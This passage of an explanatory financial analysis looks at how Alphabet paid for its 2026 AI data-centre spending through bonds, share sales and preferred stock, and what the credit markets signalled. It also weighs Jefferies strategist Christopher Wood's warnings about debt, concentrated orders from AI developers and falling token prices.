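*AI capex guidance and stock returns*, a bachelor's thesis from Aalto University in Finland, studies companies much more like Alphabet. It covers earnings announcements by five very large US technology companies from 2019 to 2025. After controlling for whether earnings beat or missed forecasts, it found that neither raising capex guidance nor describing the spending as AI-related had a reliable effect on stock returns. Cuts in guidance were associated with higher abnormal returns than unchanged or unclear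 guidance, the opposite of what McConnell and Muscarella found.

The thesis is only modest evidence, because five companies over seven years give at most about 140 announcements, and probably few of them contained cuts. Its findings are consistent with Alphabet's mixed record in 2025 and 2026, and Oracle's rise in October looks like the reaction to cuts that it describes.

Returns over the following years are less encouraging for companies that spend heavily. Titman, Wei and Xie (2003), in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, ranked US companies by how much they had increased their capex relative to sales:

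abnormal investment = (capex ÷ sales this year) ÷ (average capex ÷ sales over the previous three years) − 1

A company that keeps its capital spending in line with its sales scores zero. From 1973 to 1996, shares in the companies with the highest scores returned about 2% a year less than shares in those with the lowest, after adjusting for size, valuation and recent performance. The gap lasted five years.

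Titman and colleagues suspect that managers like to build empires and that investors are slow to notice. Two of their results support this. About a quarter of the first year's gap arose in the 12 trading days around earnings announcements, as if the results kept disappointing investors. The gap also disappeared between 1984 and 1989, when companies that wasted money risked a hostile takeover.

Alphabet would rank very high on the paper's measure. If its 2026 revenue is about $500 billion, its capital spending will be about 40% of sales, compared with an average of 16% over the previous three years, which gives a score of about 1.5. Like the companies where the gap was widest, it also has strong operating cash flow and little debt relative to its market value. A hostile takeover is very unlikely, because Alphabet's founders hold special shares with ten votes each.

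That study's result is an average over thousands of companies, though, most of which did not have hundreds of billions of dollars in signed orders. Even if Alphabet's shares lag by 2% a year, nobody could distinguish that from ordinary price movements, because the shares often gain or lose as much in a single day.

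## Borrowing, share sales and the bond market

In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet raised about $147 billion by borrowing and selling new shares, far more than it needed to cover its negative free cash flow of about $15 billion over the second and third quarters. The terms investors accepted are further evidence of how they see the company, but lenders mainly care whether Alphabet will repay them, while shareholders also care how much the data centres will earn.

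### Where the money came from and where it went

The cash-flow statement that Alphabet published for the first half of 2026 shows what else the company was paying for.

| Money in | | Money out | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from the business | $84.9 billion | Capex | $80.6 billion |
| New debt, minus repayments | $51.0 billion | Acquisitions | $33.7 billion |
| New ordinary shares | $30.5 billion | Stakes in unlisted companies, minus sales | $20.4 billion |
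| New preferred shares | $19.1 billion | Taxes on employees' shares | $12.1 billion |
| Sales of stakes in subsidiaries | $3.8 billion | Tradable securities, minus sales | $9.8 billion |
| | | Dividends and other items | $7.4 billion |
| | | Added to cash | $25.2 billion |
| **Total** | **$189 billion** | **Total** | **$189 billion** |

Cash from the business covered all of Alphabet's capital spending over the half-year. The money raised from borrowing and share sales matches its other uses of cash more closely, especially the $29.5 billion purchase of the cybersecurity company Wiz, the stakes in unlisted companies and the increase in cash. But money from bonds and money from advertising are interchangeable, so nobody can say which paid for a particular server. Without the outside money, Alphabet would have had to buy less, build less or use up its reserves.

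In the third quarter, Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from new notes (bonds) and $12.4 billion from new shares, Rijo reported. The total was more than four times the quarter's cash shortfall.

Alphabet also saved cash by stopping share buybacks. It spent $28.3 billion on them in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first nine months of 2026, although its board had approved another $69.5 billion. At the 2025 pace, it would have needed an extra $42 billion over those nine months.

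### How the debt grew

Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $98.2 billion in June 2026. *Alphabet borrows $100bn to pay for AI investments* (Saran, 2026) gives a starting point of $16 billion, which looks too low for a one-year comparison. Alphabet had at least $11 billion of older notes at the start of 2025 and borrowed a net $13 billion in the first half of that year, so it probably owed about $24 billion in June 2025. On that estimate, its debt roughly quadrupled in a year.

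Alphabet sold notes in six currencies in the first half of 2026.

| Currency | Amount | Average interest rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | $20.0 billion | 4.80% | 15 years |
| Euro | $10.2 billion | 3.90% | 13 years |
| Sterling | $7.3 billion | 5.31% | 31 years |
| Canadian dollar | $6.0 billion | 4.35% | 15 years |
| Swiss franc | $3.8 billion | 1.06% | 10 years |
| Yen | $3.6 billion | 2.65% | 8 years |

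These notes cost about $2.1 billion a year in interest, or 4.2% of the amount borrowed. Alphabet can easily afford that, since its operating income in the second quarter was 25 times its total interest cost of $1.6 billion. That total includes the interest it added to the cost of unfinished buildings.

The long repayment dates reduce one risk for Alphabet, because it won't need to find new lenders soon if investors become less willing to lend to it. One of the sterling notes runs for 100 years. But even a 15-year note will outlast two successive sets of servers with six-year lives. If AI computing proved less profitable than expected, Alphabet would still owe interest long after it had scrapped the equipment.

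Alphabet kept borrowing after June. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026) gives nine-month totals of $45 billion in dollar notes and $35.8 billion in other currencies. Subtracting first-half borrowing leaves about $25 billion in dollars and $4 billion in other currencies for the third quarter. Alphabet's long-term debt was therefore probably about $127 billion at the end of September, not counting changes in exchange rates. In November it borrowed another €6 billion (about $6.7 billion) and sold its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars.

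### The share sales

Alphabet also raised $49.6 billion in June by selling shares, after years of buying them back. It sold $20.5 billion of ordinary shares to the public, at about $355 for Class A and $352 for Class C. Berkshire Hathaway bought another $10 billion. The other $19 billion came from convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend until it turns into ordinary shares in 2029.

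At the same time, Alphabet set up an "at-the-market" programme, which lets it gradually sell up to $40 billion of additional shares at the current market price. This brings the total it could raise to almost $90 billion.

The programme is mainly meant to pay taxes on employees' shares. When an employee receives shares as pay, Alphabet keeps some of them and pays the employee's income tax in cash. This cost about $6 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026. Free cash flow is calculated before these payments, so Alphabet needs more cash than that figure suggests.

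On the July call, Ashkenazi said that Alphabet funds itself first from operating cash, then from debt, and last from equity. Economists call this the "pecking order". The standard explanation is that managers know more about their company than outsiders do, so when they sell shares, investors suspect the managers think the shares are overpriced. Selling bonds sends a weaker signal, because a bond's value depends much less on what the managers know.

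Alphabet's financing in the second quarter didn't closely follow Ashkenazi's order. It raised more than twice as much from shares as from notes, which brought in $20.3 billion, according to btw.media. It could have borrowed more, since it did so a few months later. The order is better understood as a preference than as a rule to use up one source before turning to the next. Selling shares also protects a company's credit rating, because shareholders cannot demand repayment.

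The share sale was also cheap by one measure. Excluding investment gains, Alphabet earned $2.85 a share in the second quarter, an annual rate of $11.40, and it sold the new shares at about $353 each. Existing shareholders therefore gave up current earnings worth 3.2% of the money raised, compared with interest of 4.8% on the dollar notes, or about 3.9% after the tax saving. However, new shareholders also have a claim on all future growth in earnings, whereas interest on the notes is fixed.

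In July, Ashkenazi also said that Alphabet did not plan to return to the equity market, apart from the programme for employee taxes. Alphabet then sold $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, most likely under that programme. The amount was about twice the average quarterly tax payment in the first half, so Alphabet may have been covering taxes from earlier in the year or raising money for later ones. If all $12.4 billion came from the programme, $27.6 billion remained. That would last more than a year if Alphabet sold only enough to cover its taxes at the first-half rate, but only a little over two quarters at the third-quarter rate.

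### Who bears the risk

Holders of Alphabet's ordinary shares, preferred stock and bonds would lose money in different situations. A bondholder receives fixed interest, then the original sum when the bond matures. If Alphabet failed, it would have to pay bondholders before preferred shareholders, and ordinary shareholders would receive anything left.

Each $1,000 of Alphabet's preferred stock pays $62.50 a year. On about 15 May 2029 it will convert into Class A or Class C shares, and the number depends on the share price at the time. For the Class A version:

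- Below about $355, the holder receives 2.816 shares, which are worth less than $1,000.
- Between about $355 and $444, the holder receives shares worth exactly $1,000.
- Above $444, the holder receives 2.252 shares, which are worth more than $1,000.

The next table compares three ways of investing $1,000 in Alphabet in June 2026: a three-year bond with an assumed interest rate of 4%, the preferred stock, and Class A shares at the June sale price. It includes interest and dividends at the current rate.

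| Share price in May 2029 | Bond | Preferred stock | Ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $1,120 | $750 | $570 |
| $300 | $1,120 | $1,030 | $850 |
| $400 | $1,120 | $1,180 | $1,130 |
| $500 | $1,120 | $1,310 | $1,410 |

The preferred stock behaves much more like shares than like a bond. Its holders bear the full fall in the share price below $355, receiving dividends as compensation, and give up part of the gain if the price rises a lot. By 24 November the shares were at $279.05. At that price, $1,000 of preferred stock would convert into shares worth $786, and buyers of Class A shares in the June sale had lost 21%.

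Existing shareholders were better off because Alphabet sold shares in June instead of waiting. The 86 million ordinary shares that brought in $30.5 billion would have raised about $24 billion at the November price. The June sales slightly reduce those shareholders' stake in the company, as the number of shares will rise by just over 1% once the preferred stock converts.

Borrowing leaves the risk with existing shareholders. Suppose Alphabet borrows $10 billion at 5% for a data centre. It owes lenders $500 million a year in interest, however much the data centre earns. If the data centre earns $1.5 billion a year before interest, shareholders keep $1 billion. If it earns $200 million, they lose $300 million.

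### How to read a credit spread

A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until repayment. Much of the yield does not depend on the borrower. When Alphabet sold its first Hong Kong and Singapore dollar bonds on 12 November, yields ranged from 2.5% on a Singapore dollar bond to 5.2% on a ten-year Hong Kong dollar bond, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026). The difference came mainly from interest rates in the two currencies and the length of the loans.

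Investors therefore look at the credit spread, the extra yield over a government bond of similar length:

credit spread = company bond yield − government bond yield

If a ten-year company bond yields 5.3% and a ten-year government bond yields 4.7%, the spread is 0.6 percentage points, or 60 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A spread should at least cover the losses that lenders expect:

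expected yearly loss = yearly chance of default × share of the money lost in a default

If lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, a spread of 0.6 percentage points would cover a 1% chance of default each year.

Alphabet's debt includes $500 million of floating-rate notes from 2025, which pay 0.52 percentage points more than a benchmark rate for nearly risk-free overnight loans. By the same calculation, that margin is enough to cover a default chance of almost 0.9% a year. Companies with very high credit ratings have defaulted far less often than that, so most of the margin must compensate investors for other things, such as the risk that the notes will be hard to sell at a good price.

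Spreads can therefore rise without lenders thinking that default has become more likely. A pension fund that already owns a lot of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta bonds may want a higher yield before it buys more, because it doesn't want to depend too much on one industry. *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reported that JPMorgan's strategists gave this kind of explanation in July, attributing the rise in hyperscaler spreads to investors adjusting to faster bond sales. It also reported that Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle had sold more than $300 billion of bonds since the start of 2025.

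Credit default swaps give a more direct price for default risk. The buyer of a swap pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. In late July, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt for five years cost a record $212,000 a year, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt*. Assuming the same 60% loss, that fee would cover a default chance of about 3.5% a year. Axios reported that swap prices had also crept up for technology companies with better credit than Oracle, but that worries about them were relatively small.

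### Demand for hyperscaler bonds in July

Before a company sets the final terms of a bond sale, its banks collect orders. The cover ratio compares those orders with the amount on offer:

cover ratio = orders ÷ value of bonds offered

The ratio for hyperscalers fell from nearly 5 in February 2026 to below 2 in July, according to figures Ma reported from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo. The ratio for all investment-grade bonds, which have a low risk of default, fell by only about half a point. Investors had therefore become more cautious about hyperscalers in particular. Slok suggested that these companies might have to offer wider spreads to sell more debt.

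Amazon had just done so in early July, when it offered an extra 18 to 21 basis points of yield on the longest bonds in a $25 billion sale. Orders were 2.5 times the amount on offer, down from 3.2 times at its sale in March. Bank of America told clients that investors were "pushing back". Amazon's ratio was still above Apollo's July average for hyperscalers, so either other sales drew fewer orders relative to their size or Apollo counts orders differently.

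The fall in the cover ratio probably exaggerates the fall in demand, because investors often order more than they want. A fund that wants $10 million of a popular bond may order $30 million, expecting to receive only a third of it. If it expects to receive its whole order, it orders $10 million. If every investor cut its order in this way, the cover ratio would fall from 3 to 1, even though they all wanted the same amount of bonds as before.

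The extra yield also cost little. Even if Amazon had paid 20 basis points more on all $25 billion, the cost would have been $50 million a year. Paying one percentage point more on all of Alphabet's roughly $127 billion of debt would cost about $1.3 billion a year, less than 1% of its operating income at the third-quarter pace. A company as profitable as Alphabet should worry more about whether it can keep selling bonds in such large amounts. The risk factors in Alphabet's July filing include a new warning that difficulty raising money could restrict its ability to invest.

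Axios, using data from S&P Global, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had raised nearly $302 billion from bonds and new shares by 22 July. Alphabet had sold about $101 billion of notes and shares by the end of June, roughly a third of that total.

### The November bond sales

Alphabet's euro bond sale on 2 November, five days after its third-quarter results, was a good test of demand. Investors ordered more than €17 billion of bonds, according to *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (Kitson, 2026). Orders were at least 2.8 times the €6 billion on offer, a cover ratio well above Apollo's July figure for hyperscalers.

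But Alphabet had to pay more to attract those orders. *Alphabet势将通过欧元债券发行筹集60亿欧元 付出更高溢价吸引买家* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, described the yields as clearly higher than at Alphabet's previous euro sale in May, after worries about AI spending had led investors to sell corporate bonds. A cover ratio of 2.8 is therefore weaker evidence of demand than it would have been at May's yields.

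The Hong Kong and Singapore bonds drew early orders of about $5 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026), whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars. That figure includes orders from the banks arranging the sale, which are weaker evidence of demand than outside investors' orders because the banks have a stake in the sale's success. Still, the sales showed that Alphabet could find lenders in new markets two weeks after its shares' worst day ever. They also let it borrow without adding to the supply of dollar bonds, which had grown so quickly that investors were asking for higher yields.

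### Credit ratings

Rating agencies also judge how likely a company is to repay its debt, and few companies have higher ratings than Alphabet. In 2025 S&P rated Alphabet AA+, its second-highest grade, and Moody's rated it Aa2, its third-highest.

In July 2026 Moody's said that credit metrics, such as debt compared with profit, were "still very strong" for most of the hyperscalers. It also saw "a material shift in the structure of their balance sheets", because even cash-rich companies were now borrowing heavily. Moody's saw no imminent risk to the group's investment-grade ratings, according to *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever* (Ma, 2026).

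Alphabet's AA+ rating is eight steps above the lowest investment-grade rating, so it could fall several steps and still be investment grade. Moody's described the companies as moving from an "asset-light" business of software and intellectual property to one that needs unprecedented investment. A software company can cut its spending quickly when sales fall, so it is safer at a given level of debt than a company with half-built data centres and long supply contracts.

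### Cash and securities

Alphabet had $242.5 billion of cash and tradable securities in June, about two and a half times its long-term debt. But $80 billion of that was its restricted SpaceX stock.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and tradable securities | $126.8 billion | $242.5 billion |
| Of which SpaceX shares | none | $80.0 billion |
| Long-term debt | $46.5 billion | $98.2 billion |
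| Cash and securities minus debt | $80.3 billion | $144.3 billion |
| The same, without SpaceX | $80.3 billion | $64.3 billion |

Excluding its SpaceX shares, Alphabet's net cash (cash and securities minus debt) fell by $16 billion between December and June, even though it raised $49.6 billion from shareholders in that period. If it had borrowed that money instead, its net cash in June would have been only about $15 billion. Alphabet was in no danger of running out of money, but it was using up its reserves faster than the headline figure suggests.

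Alphabet could also borrow up to $25 billion through short-term notes and had used none of that in June. It owned $131.5 billion of unlisted investments, but these would be hard to sell quickly, and their value, like that of Alphabet's data centres, depends partly on enthusiasm for AI.

### Leases, purchase contracts and guarantees

Alphabet has also committed to large payments that are not counted as debt. The September figures below come from Rijo, except for the estimate of debt.

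| Obligation | June 2026 | September 2026 | When Alphabet has to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term debt | $98.2 billion | about $127 billion | On fixed dates |
| Leases that have not started | $85.2 billion | $130.5 billion | Once the lease starts, whether or not Alphabet uses the building |
| Long-term purchase contracts | $707.0 billion | $924.4 billion | Mostly as suppliers deliver |
| Backstops and guarantees | $51.4 billion | $98.5 billion | Only if another company fails to pay |

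The leases are the most similar to debt. When a lease starts, Alphabet will record a liability for the future rent, but at less than the full amount because money due later is worth less than money today. For example, if Alphabet paid the $130.5 billion evenly over 15 years, or $8.7 billion a year, the liability at a 5% interest rate would be about $90 billion, equal to about 70% of its debt in September.

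Purchase contracts differ from debt because Alphabet will receive something in return for its future payments. If it agrees to buy $10 billion of chips in 2028 and demand for AI holds up, it pays $10 billion and receives chips worth about that much. If demand collapses and it can resell the chips for only $4 billion, it loses $6 billion. With a $10 billion bond, it has already received and probably spent the money, and it has to repay the full $10 billion in either case. Much of the purchase total will also become future capital spending, so adding it to forecasts of that spending would count the same chips twice.

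Some of Alphabet's energy contracts are more like debt than its chip orders are, because "take-or-pay" terms require the company to pay for a minimum amount of electricity even if it doesn't use it. These contracts run for up to 26 years.

In June, Alphabet's maximum exposure under its data-centre backstops was $43.8 billion, but it valued the liability at $0.8 billion. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet can use the building itself or rent it to someone else. Like the cloud backlog, that right would protect Alphabet least if demand for AI fell generally.

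Two larger totals that circulated in 2026 combine different kinds of obligation. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei estimated in July that five US technology companies had $1.65 trillion of "hidden debt", more than the $1.35 trillion of debt on their balance sheets. Ma explained that this can include contracts to buy chips and servers as well as data-centre leases. Companies disclose these in the notes to their accounts, so "hidden" is slightly misleading. Moody's put off-balance-sheet obligations at $1.2 trillion and described them as equivalent to debt. More than $820 billion of that was for data centres still under construction.

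Alphabet's June filing lists $811.0 billion in purchase commitments and similar contracts, including $200.7 billion due within a year. That would be about half of Nikkei's total for all five companies, so Nikkei probably used earlier filings or left out some contracts.

For October, Rijo reports $1.08 trillion of commitments for Alphabet alone. This may be an update of the $811.0 billion figure, which combines short-term orders with long-term purchase contracts. It may instead be the sum of $924.4 billion of purchase contracts, $130.5 billion of future leases and roughly $24 billion of rent on existing leases. Either way, most of the total is for chips, components and energy that Alphabet has yet to receive. Alphabet can no longer easily cancel this spending, but counting it all as debt would overstate what the company owes roughly eightfold.

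### What bond prices say about returns

If everything Alphabet buys with its 2026 capital budget turned out to be worthless, shareholders would lose about $200 billion, or $16 a share. Bondholders would probably lose nothing, because Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, had operating income of $39.2 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, it would earn more in a year, before tax, than Alphabet's total debt.

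If the same equipment instead earned 30% a year, shareholders would do very well, but bondholders would receive the same interest. A narrow spread is therefore compatible with a return of 30%, 5% or zero. It shows only that lenders expect Alphabet's other businesses to survive a bad investment.

A large rise in Alphabet's spread would be more informative, particularly if the spreads of other highly rated companies stayed the same. It could mean that lenders had begun to doubt Search as well, since Search profits are their main protection if AI computing earns less than expected. The higher yields in November are weak evidence of this, because investors were also selling other companies' bonds and Alphabet was adding to an already large supply of bonds.

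Stock and bond investors can react differently to the same results. On 29 October, Alphabet's market value fell by about $500 billion. Four days later, lenders offered the company almost three times the amount it had asked for, but at a higher interest rate.

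## Jefferies' July 2026 warnings about debt and returns

In July, the investment bank Jefferies argued that the AI spending boom would end when investors turned against it, rather than when the companies chose to cut back. It based this argument on cash flow, debt, cloud orders and competition from Chinese AI models. Alphabet could still borrow in November.

### Who wrote the warnings

The warnings appeared in *GREED & fear*, a newsletter that reached the public mainly through short summaries by the Indian news agency ANI. The July summaries quote the newsletter without naming its author. *Jefferies警告“2008时刻* (龙, 2026) identifies him as Christopher Wood, Jefferies' global head of equity strategy, in an account of his October report.

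Wood had already warned of an "AI capex arms race" in November 2025. *Jefferies’ Chris Wood called Japan’s crash and the U.S. housing bubble* (Austin, 2025) credits him with spotting those two bubbles and the dotcom boom before many others. That record deserves some weight, but a list of correct warnings doesn't show how many of his other warnings were wrong or much too early.

Jefferies' own analysts were recommending Alphabet's shares at the time. Brent Thill, who covers the company, rated them a "buy" in June with a target price of $445, according to dpa-AFX's *JEFFERIES stuft Alphabet A-Aktie auf 'Buy'* (2026). The agency's notices of 21 July, 3 August and 15 October give the same rating and target. The target was 30% above the share price just before the July results. Fortune (2026) reported that at least six other firms cut their targets after those results. By November Jefferies had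 lowered its target to $400 but still rated the shares a buy.

Wood and Thill could both be right. A target price is usually a forecast for about a year ahead, while Wood is predicting how the boom will end for a whole group of companies. Wood's warnings are not Jefferies' view of Alphabet.

### The three July reports

The Tribune's *AI capex cycle likely to end with market pushback, not spending cuts* (5 July 2026) reported the claim that investors would end the boom. Wood expected this to happen when investors noticed how much of the hyperscalers' money was going to chip suppliers in Korea and Taiwan.

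ANI's 24 July summary, *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks* (2026), is mostly about debt. It puts the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta at $695 billion in 2026 and $870 billion in 2027. It also reports that remaining performance obligations, or signed orders, at the first three companies and Oracle rose 184% in a year to $2.1 trillion.

About 28 July, Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* (2026) reported the harshest version of the warning. Capital destruction means that investors pay for assets that turn out to be worth far less than they cost. Wood called this the most likely long-term outcome in the United States, arguing that cheap Chinese models would take the market. The article's capital spending figures match those in the 24 July story, so both may summarise the same issue of the newsletter.

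Together, the reports make an argument with four premises:

1. Capital spending uses up most of the cash that the hyperscalers' businesses generate.
2. The companies borrow to fill the gap.
3. The orders that justify the new data centres come largely from a few AI developers.
4. Competition from cheap models pushes down the prices those developers can charge.

If all four are true, the developers may be unable to pay for the computing they have ordered, while the hyperscalers still have to repay their debt. Global Macro Monitor's late-July blog post *The $2.5 T IOU* (2026) makes the same connection.

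### Capital spending and cash flow

In May, Wood projected that capex would equal 92% of the four hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026, up from 41% in 2023, according to ANI's *Tech Giants' $700B AI Bet Faces Uncertain Returns*. Alphabet exceeded that share, with capex at 104% of its operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026, up from 55% in 2025.

The four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Wood's October figures. Including Oracle, it was negative in the third quarter, according to Goldman Sachs research reported in 凤凰网's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026).

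The best reply to these warnings is that cash flow should catch up once the data centres are in use. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026) cites a projection by Apollo's Torsten Slok that free cash flow will start rising in 2028. The gap may widen before then. In June, JPMorgan expected the hyperscalers to generate more than $900 billion of operating cash flow in 2027 and spend more than $1.1 trillion, Fortune (2026) reported. Capex would then be about 120% of operating cash flow.

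### Borrowing to fill the gap

Wood counted $144 billion of bonds that the four companies had issued by early July, compared with $83 billion in all of 2025. Goldman's total for five companies had reached $296 billion by early November, equal to 36% of their capex for the year. This heavy borrowing matters to the boom only if it leads the companies to build less.

Econbrowser, a blog on economic policy, explains how it could, using a model from 1988. In the model, a company's own cash has a steady cost, while outside money costs more, and its cost rises as the company raises more. Suppose a data centre is expected to earn 10% a year. A company that needs a return of 8% on its own cash will build it. If the company has run out of cash and outside investors want 11%, it won't, even though the data centre's expected return hasn't changed.

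Alphabet still looks far from that limit, since it can borrow at around 4–5% and easily afford the interest. A week after Alphabet's July results, the financial data company MSCI wrote in *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* (2026) that the risk of default at most hyperscalers was "extremely remote", but it made an exception for Oracle.

Smaller companies are much closer to the limit. The yield on a five-year CoreWeave bond rose from 10% in July to 15% in October, according to an article quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). The price of insuring its debt implied a more than 60% chance of default within five years. That somewhat overstates the chance of default, because sellers of insurance also want payment for bearing the risk. If companies like CoreWeave have to stop building, Alphabet will face less competition in renting out computing,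 but it could also have to pay out on its data-centre guarantees.

### Orders from OpenAI and Anthropic

In October, Wood said that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the $2.34 trillion of orders at Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. He compared this to the credit crisis of 2008 because the hyperscalers were basing their construction on promises from customers that were still losing money.

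The comparison with 2008 is loose because a cloud company can rent its servers to others if a customer stops paying, unless demand for AI has fallen everywhere. A mortgage lender has already handed over the money when a borrower defaults. Anthropic also came close to covering its operating costs in the third quarter.

Jefferies' technology analysts reportedly estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic brought in about 45% of Google Cloud Platform's revenue in the second quarter. Alphabet doesn't publish this figure, and the estimate may be too high. If the platform makes up four-fifths of Google Cloud's revenue, 45% of the platform's revenue would be about $9 billion. Anthropic's entire revenue that quarter was about $11.6 billion, according to its later filing. Unless OpenAI paid a large part of the $9 billion, Anthropic would have been spending most of its revenue on Google. Even half the estimated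 share would be a lot for two customers.

Some of Wood's evidence against the AI developers is good news for Alphabet. In May he noted that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets and that ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI services had fallen from 77.4% to 56.7%. Over the same period, Google Gemini's share rose from 6% to 25.5%.

Wood also pointed out that hyperscalers own stakes in the developers that buy their computing. He calculated that the annual profit of four hyperscalers had grown by $222 billion, while their non-operating gains, mostly from revaluing such stakes, had grown by $224 billion. On those figures, the gains would account for the whole increase in profit. But if the profit figure is after tax, he should have deducted tax from the gains too. At the tax rate on Alphabet's second-quarter gain, about $174 billion of the gains would be left, and other profit would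 have grown by nearly $50 billion, which is still modest for companies spending about $700 billion a year.

### What OpenRouter measures

Wood's evidence for the rise of Chinese models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use hundreds of AI models through a single account. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own or rented servers. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, is one of the strongest. According to Wood, it performs about 95% as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

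| Week | Leading Chinese models | Leading US models | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 19 July 2026 | 36.4 trillion tokens | 7.4 trillion tokens | 83% |
| To 27 September 2026 | 76.1 trillion tokens | 14.2 trillion tokens | 84% |

The leading Chinese models processed only 4.4 trillion tokens a week in late April, and their use grew very fast before July. But use of the leading US models almost doubled as well in the ten weeks after late April, so the Chinese models hardly gained share.

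OpenRouter also handles only a small share of all AI model use, which Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated at just under 1%. Its figures leave out people using ChatGPT or the Gemini app and companies that buy directly from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers who choose OpenRouter are probably unusually willing to switch models, since easy switching is a large part of what it offers. A cheap new model would therefore spread faster there than among banks or hospitals.

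OpenRouter's data still helps show the direction of change among those developers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study that OpenRouter helped write, found that Chinese open models averaged 13% of weekly tokens over the year to November 2025. Their rise since then has been very large, even allowing for a different way of counting.

The table shows token use, though, not spending. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost 90% less than closed models of similar quality. If the same price gap applied between the Chinese and US models in July, the US models would have earned about two-thirds of the money spent on the two groups, with only 17% of the tokens.

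An open model also has to run on somebody's servers. If a customer stops paying for Gemini and runs Kimi K3 on Google Cloud instead, Google loses a sale of its own model but is still paid for the computing. Chinese models therefore threaten OpenAI and Anthropic more than they threaten data centre owners, unless the two companies stop paying for the computing they have ordered.

### Whether cheaper tokens mean less spending

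Wood argued in July that a "collapse in token pricing" made it unsafe to assume that language models would ever be profitable. In October he cited a market index that had fallen 52% since May, to 98 cents per million tokens.

An average price can fall without any company cutting its prices. If half of all use moves from a model that costs $2 to one that costs 20 cents, the average drops from $2 to $1.10. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020, but that prices for the most advanced models had not fallen steadily. Many customers also respond to lower prices by buying better models. A Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) seminar summary describes average prices, weighted by use, as roughly flat even though models of the same quality had become cheaper.

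When prices do fall, total spending depends on how much more customers buy. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is constant:

new spending ÷ old spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)

The table applies this to a 52% fall in price.

| Elasticity | Change in tokens used | Change in spending |
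|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | +5% | −50% |
| 1.0 | +108% | 0% |
| 1.1 | +124% | +8% |
| 1.5 | +201% | +44% |

Demirer and colleagues estimated a short-run price elasticity just above one, so spending would hold steady or grow slightly as prices fall. They saw little scope for the Jevons paradox, in which people spend much more on a resource when it gets cheaper. Aubakirova and colleagues found a much weaker link between price and use, with only 0.5–0.7% more use when prices were 10% lower. But they compared different models, and a cheap model may have few users because it is worse. Neither estimate covers the years that businesses may need to find new uses for cheap AI.

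Spending on computing can also rise while spending on tokens stays flat. Suppose an AI developer sells a million tokens for $2 and pays 80 cents for the computing. Competition then cuts the price to $1, and customers buy twice as much. The developer still takes in $2, but its computing bill doubles to $1.60, so it keeps 40 cents instead of $1.20. The cloud company's sales to the developer have doubled, but the developer is now much weaker financially. If the price had fallen because each token needed half as much computing, the bill would have stayed at 80 cents.

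A price war could therefore fill Alphabet's data centres at first but later leave its customers less able to pay. Wood has compared AI to the airline industry, which also needs heavy investment and tends to earn thin profits. Google Cloud doesn't fit that comparison yet, since its operating margin was 36% in the third quarter.

Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, responded to Wood's argument in October by pointing to strong demand and the shortage of capacity, according to Shontell (2026) in *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*. This is good evidence that the data centres are in use now, but it does little to rebut Wood's forecast, which is about prices after the shortage ends.

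### The transfer to chip suppliers

Wood measured the transfer to Asia by the combined value of the Korean and Taiwanese stock markets, which rose from $3.2 trillion at the start of 2023 to $9.8 trillion in July 2026. The $6.6 trillion increase equals more than nine years of the four hyperscalers' capex at the 2026 rate, so most of it cannot be money they have paid. It mainly reflects the profits that investors expect suppliers to make. The hyperscalers' own shares rose 180% over the same period, nearly as much as the two markets' 206%, so their shareholders gained too.

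Suppliers take a large share of the spending. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had quarterly revenue of about $40 billion and a gross margin near 68%, according to the newsletter TheWhiteBox. Alphabet avoids some of this cost by designing its own TPUs, but it still has to buy memory and manufacturing.

A high price for chips is a bad deal only if the chips earn too little, so the transfer supports the argument only if the other premises hold. The transfer may also shrink. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, reported in November that suppliers were investing more in response to the shortage of chips and memory. More supply should eventually lower prices for Alphabet, though also for its competitors.

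Since 2023 Wood has advised investors to own chipmakers instead of hyperscalers. This advice works while the hyperscalers keep buying chips, but if investors force them to stop, as he predicts, the chipmakers will lose those sales.

### How the predictions had fared by December 2026

Wood's estimates of capital spending have risen with almost every report, even though he thinks the companies should spend less.

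| Estimate published | Capex in 2026 | Capex in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| May | about $700 billion | about $800 billion |
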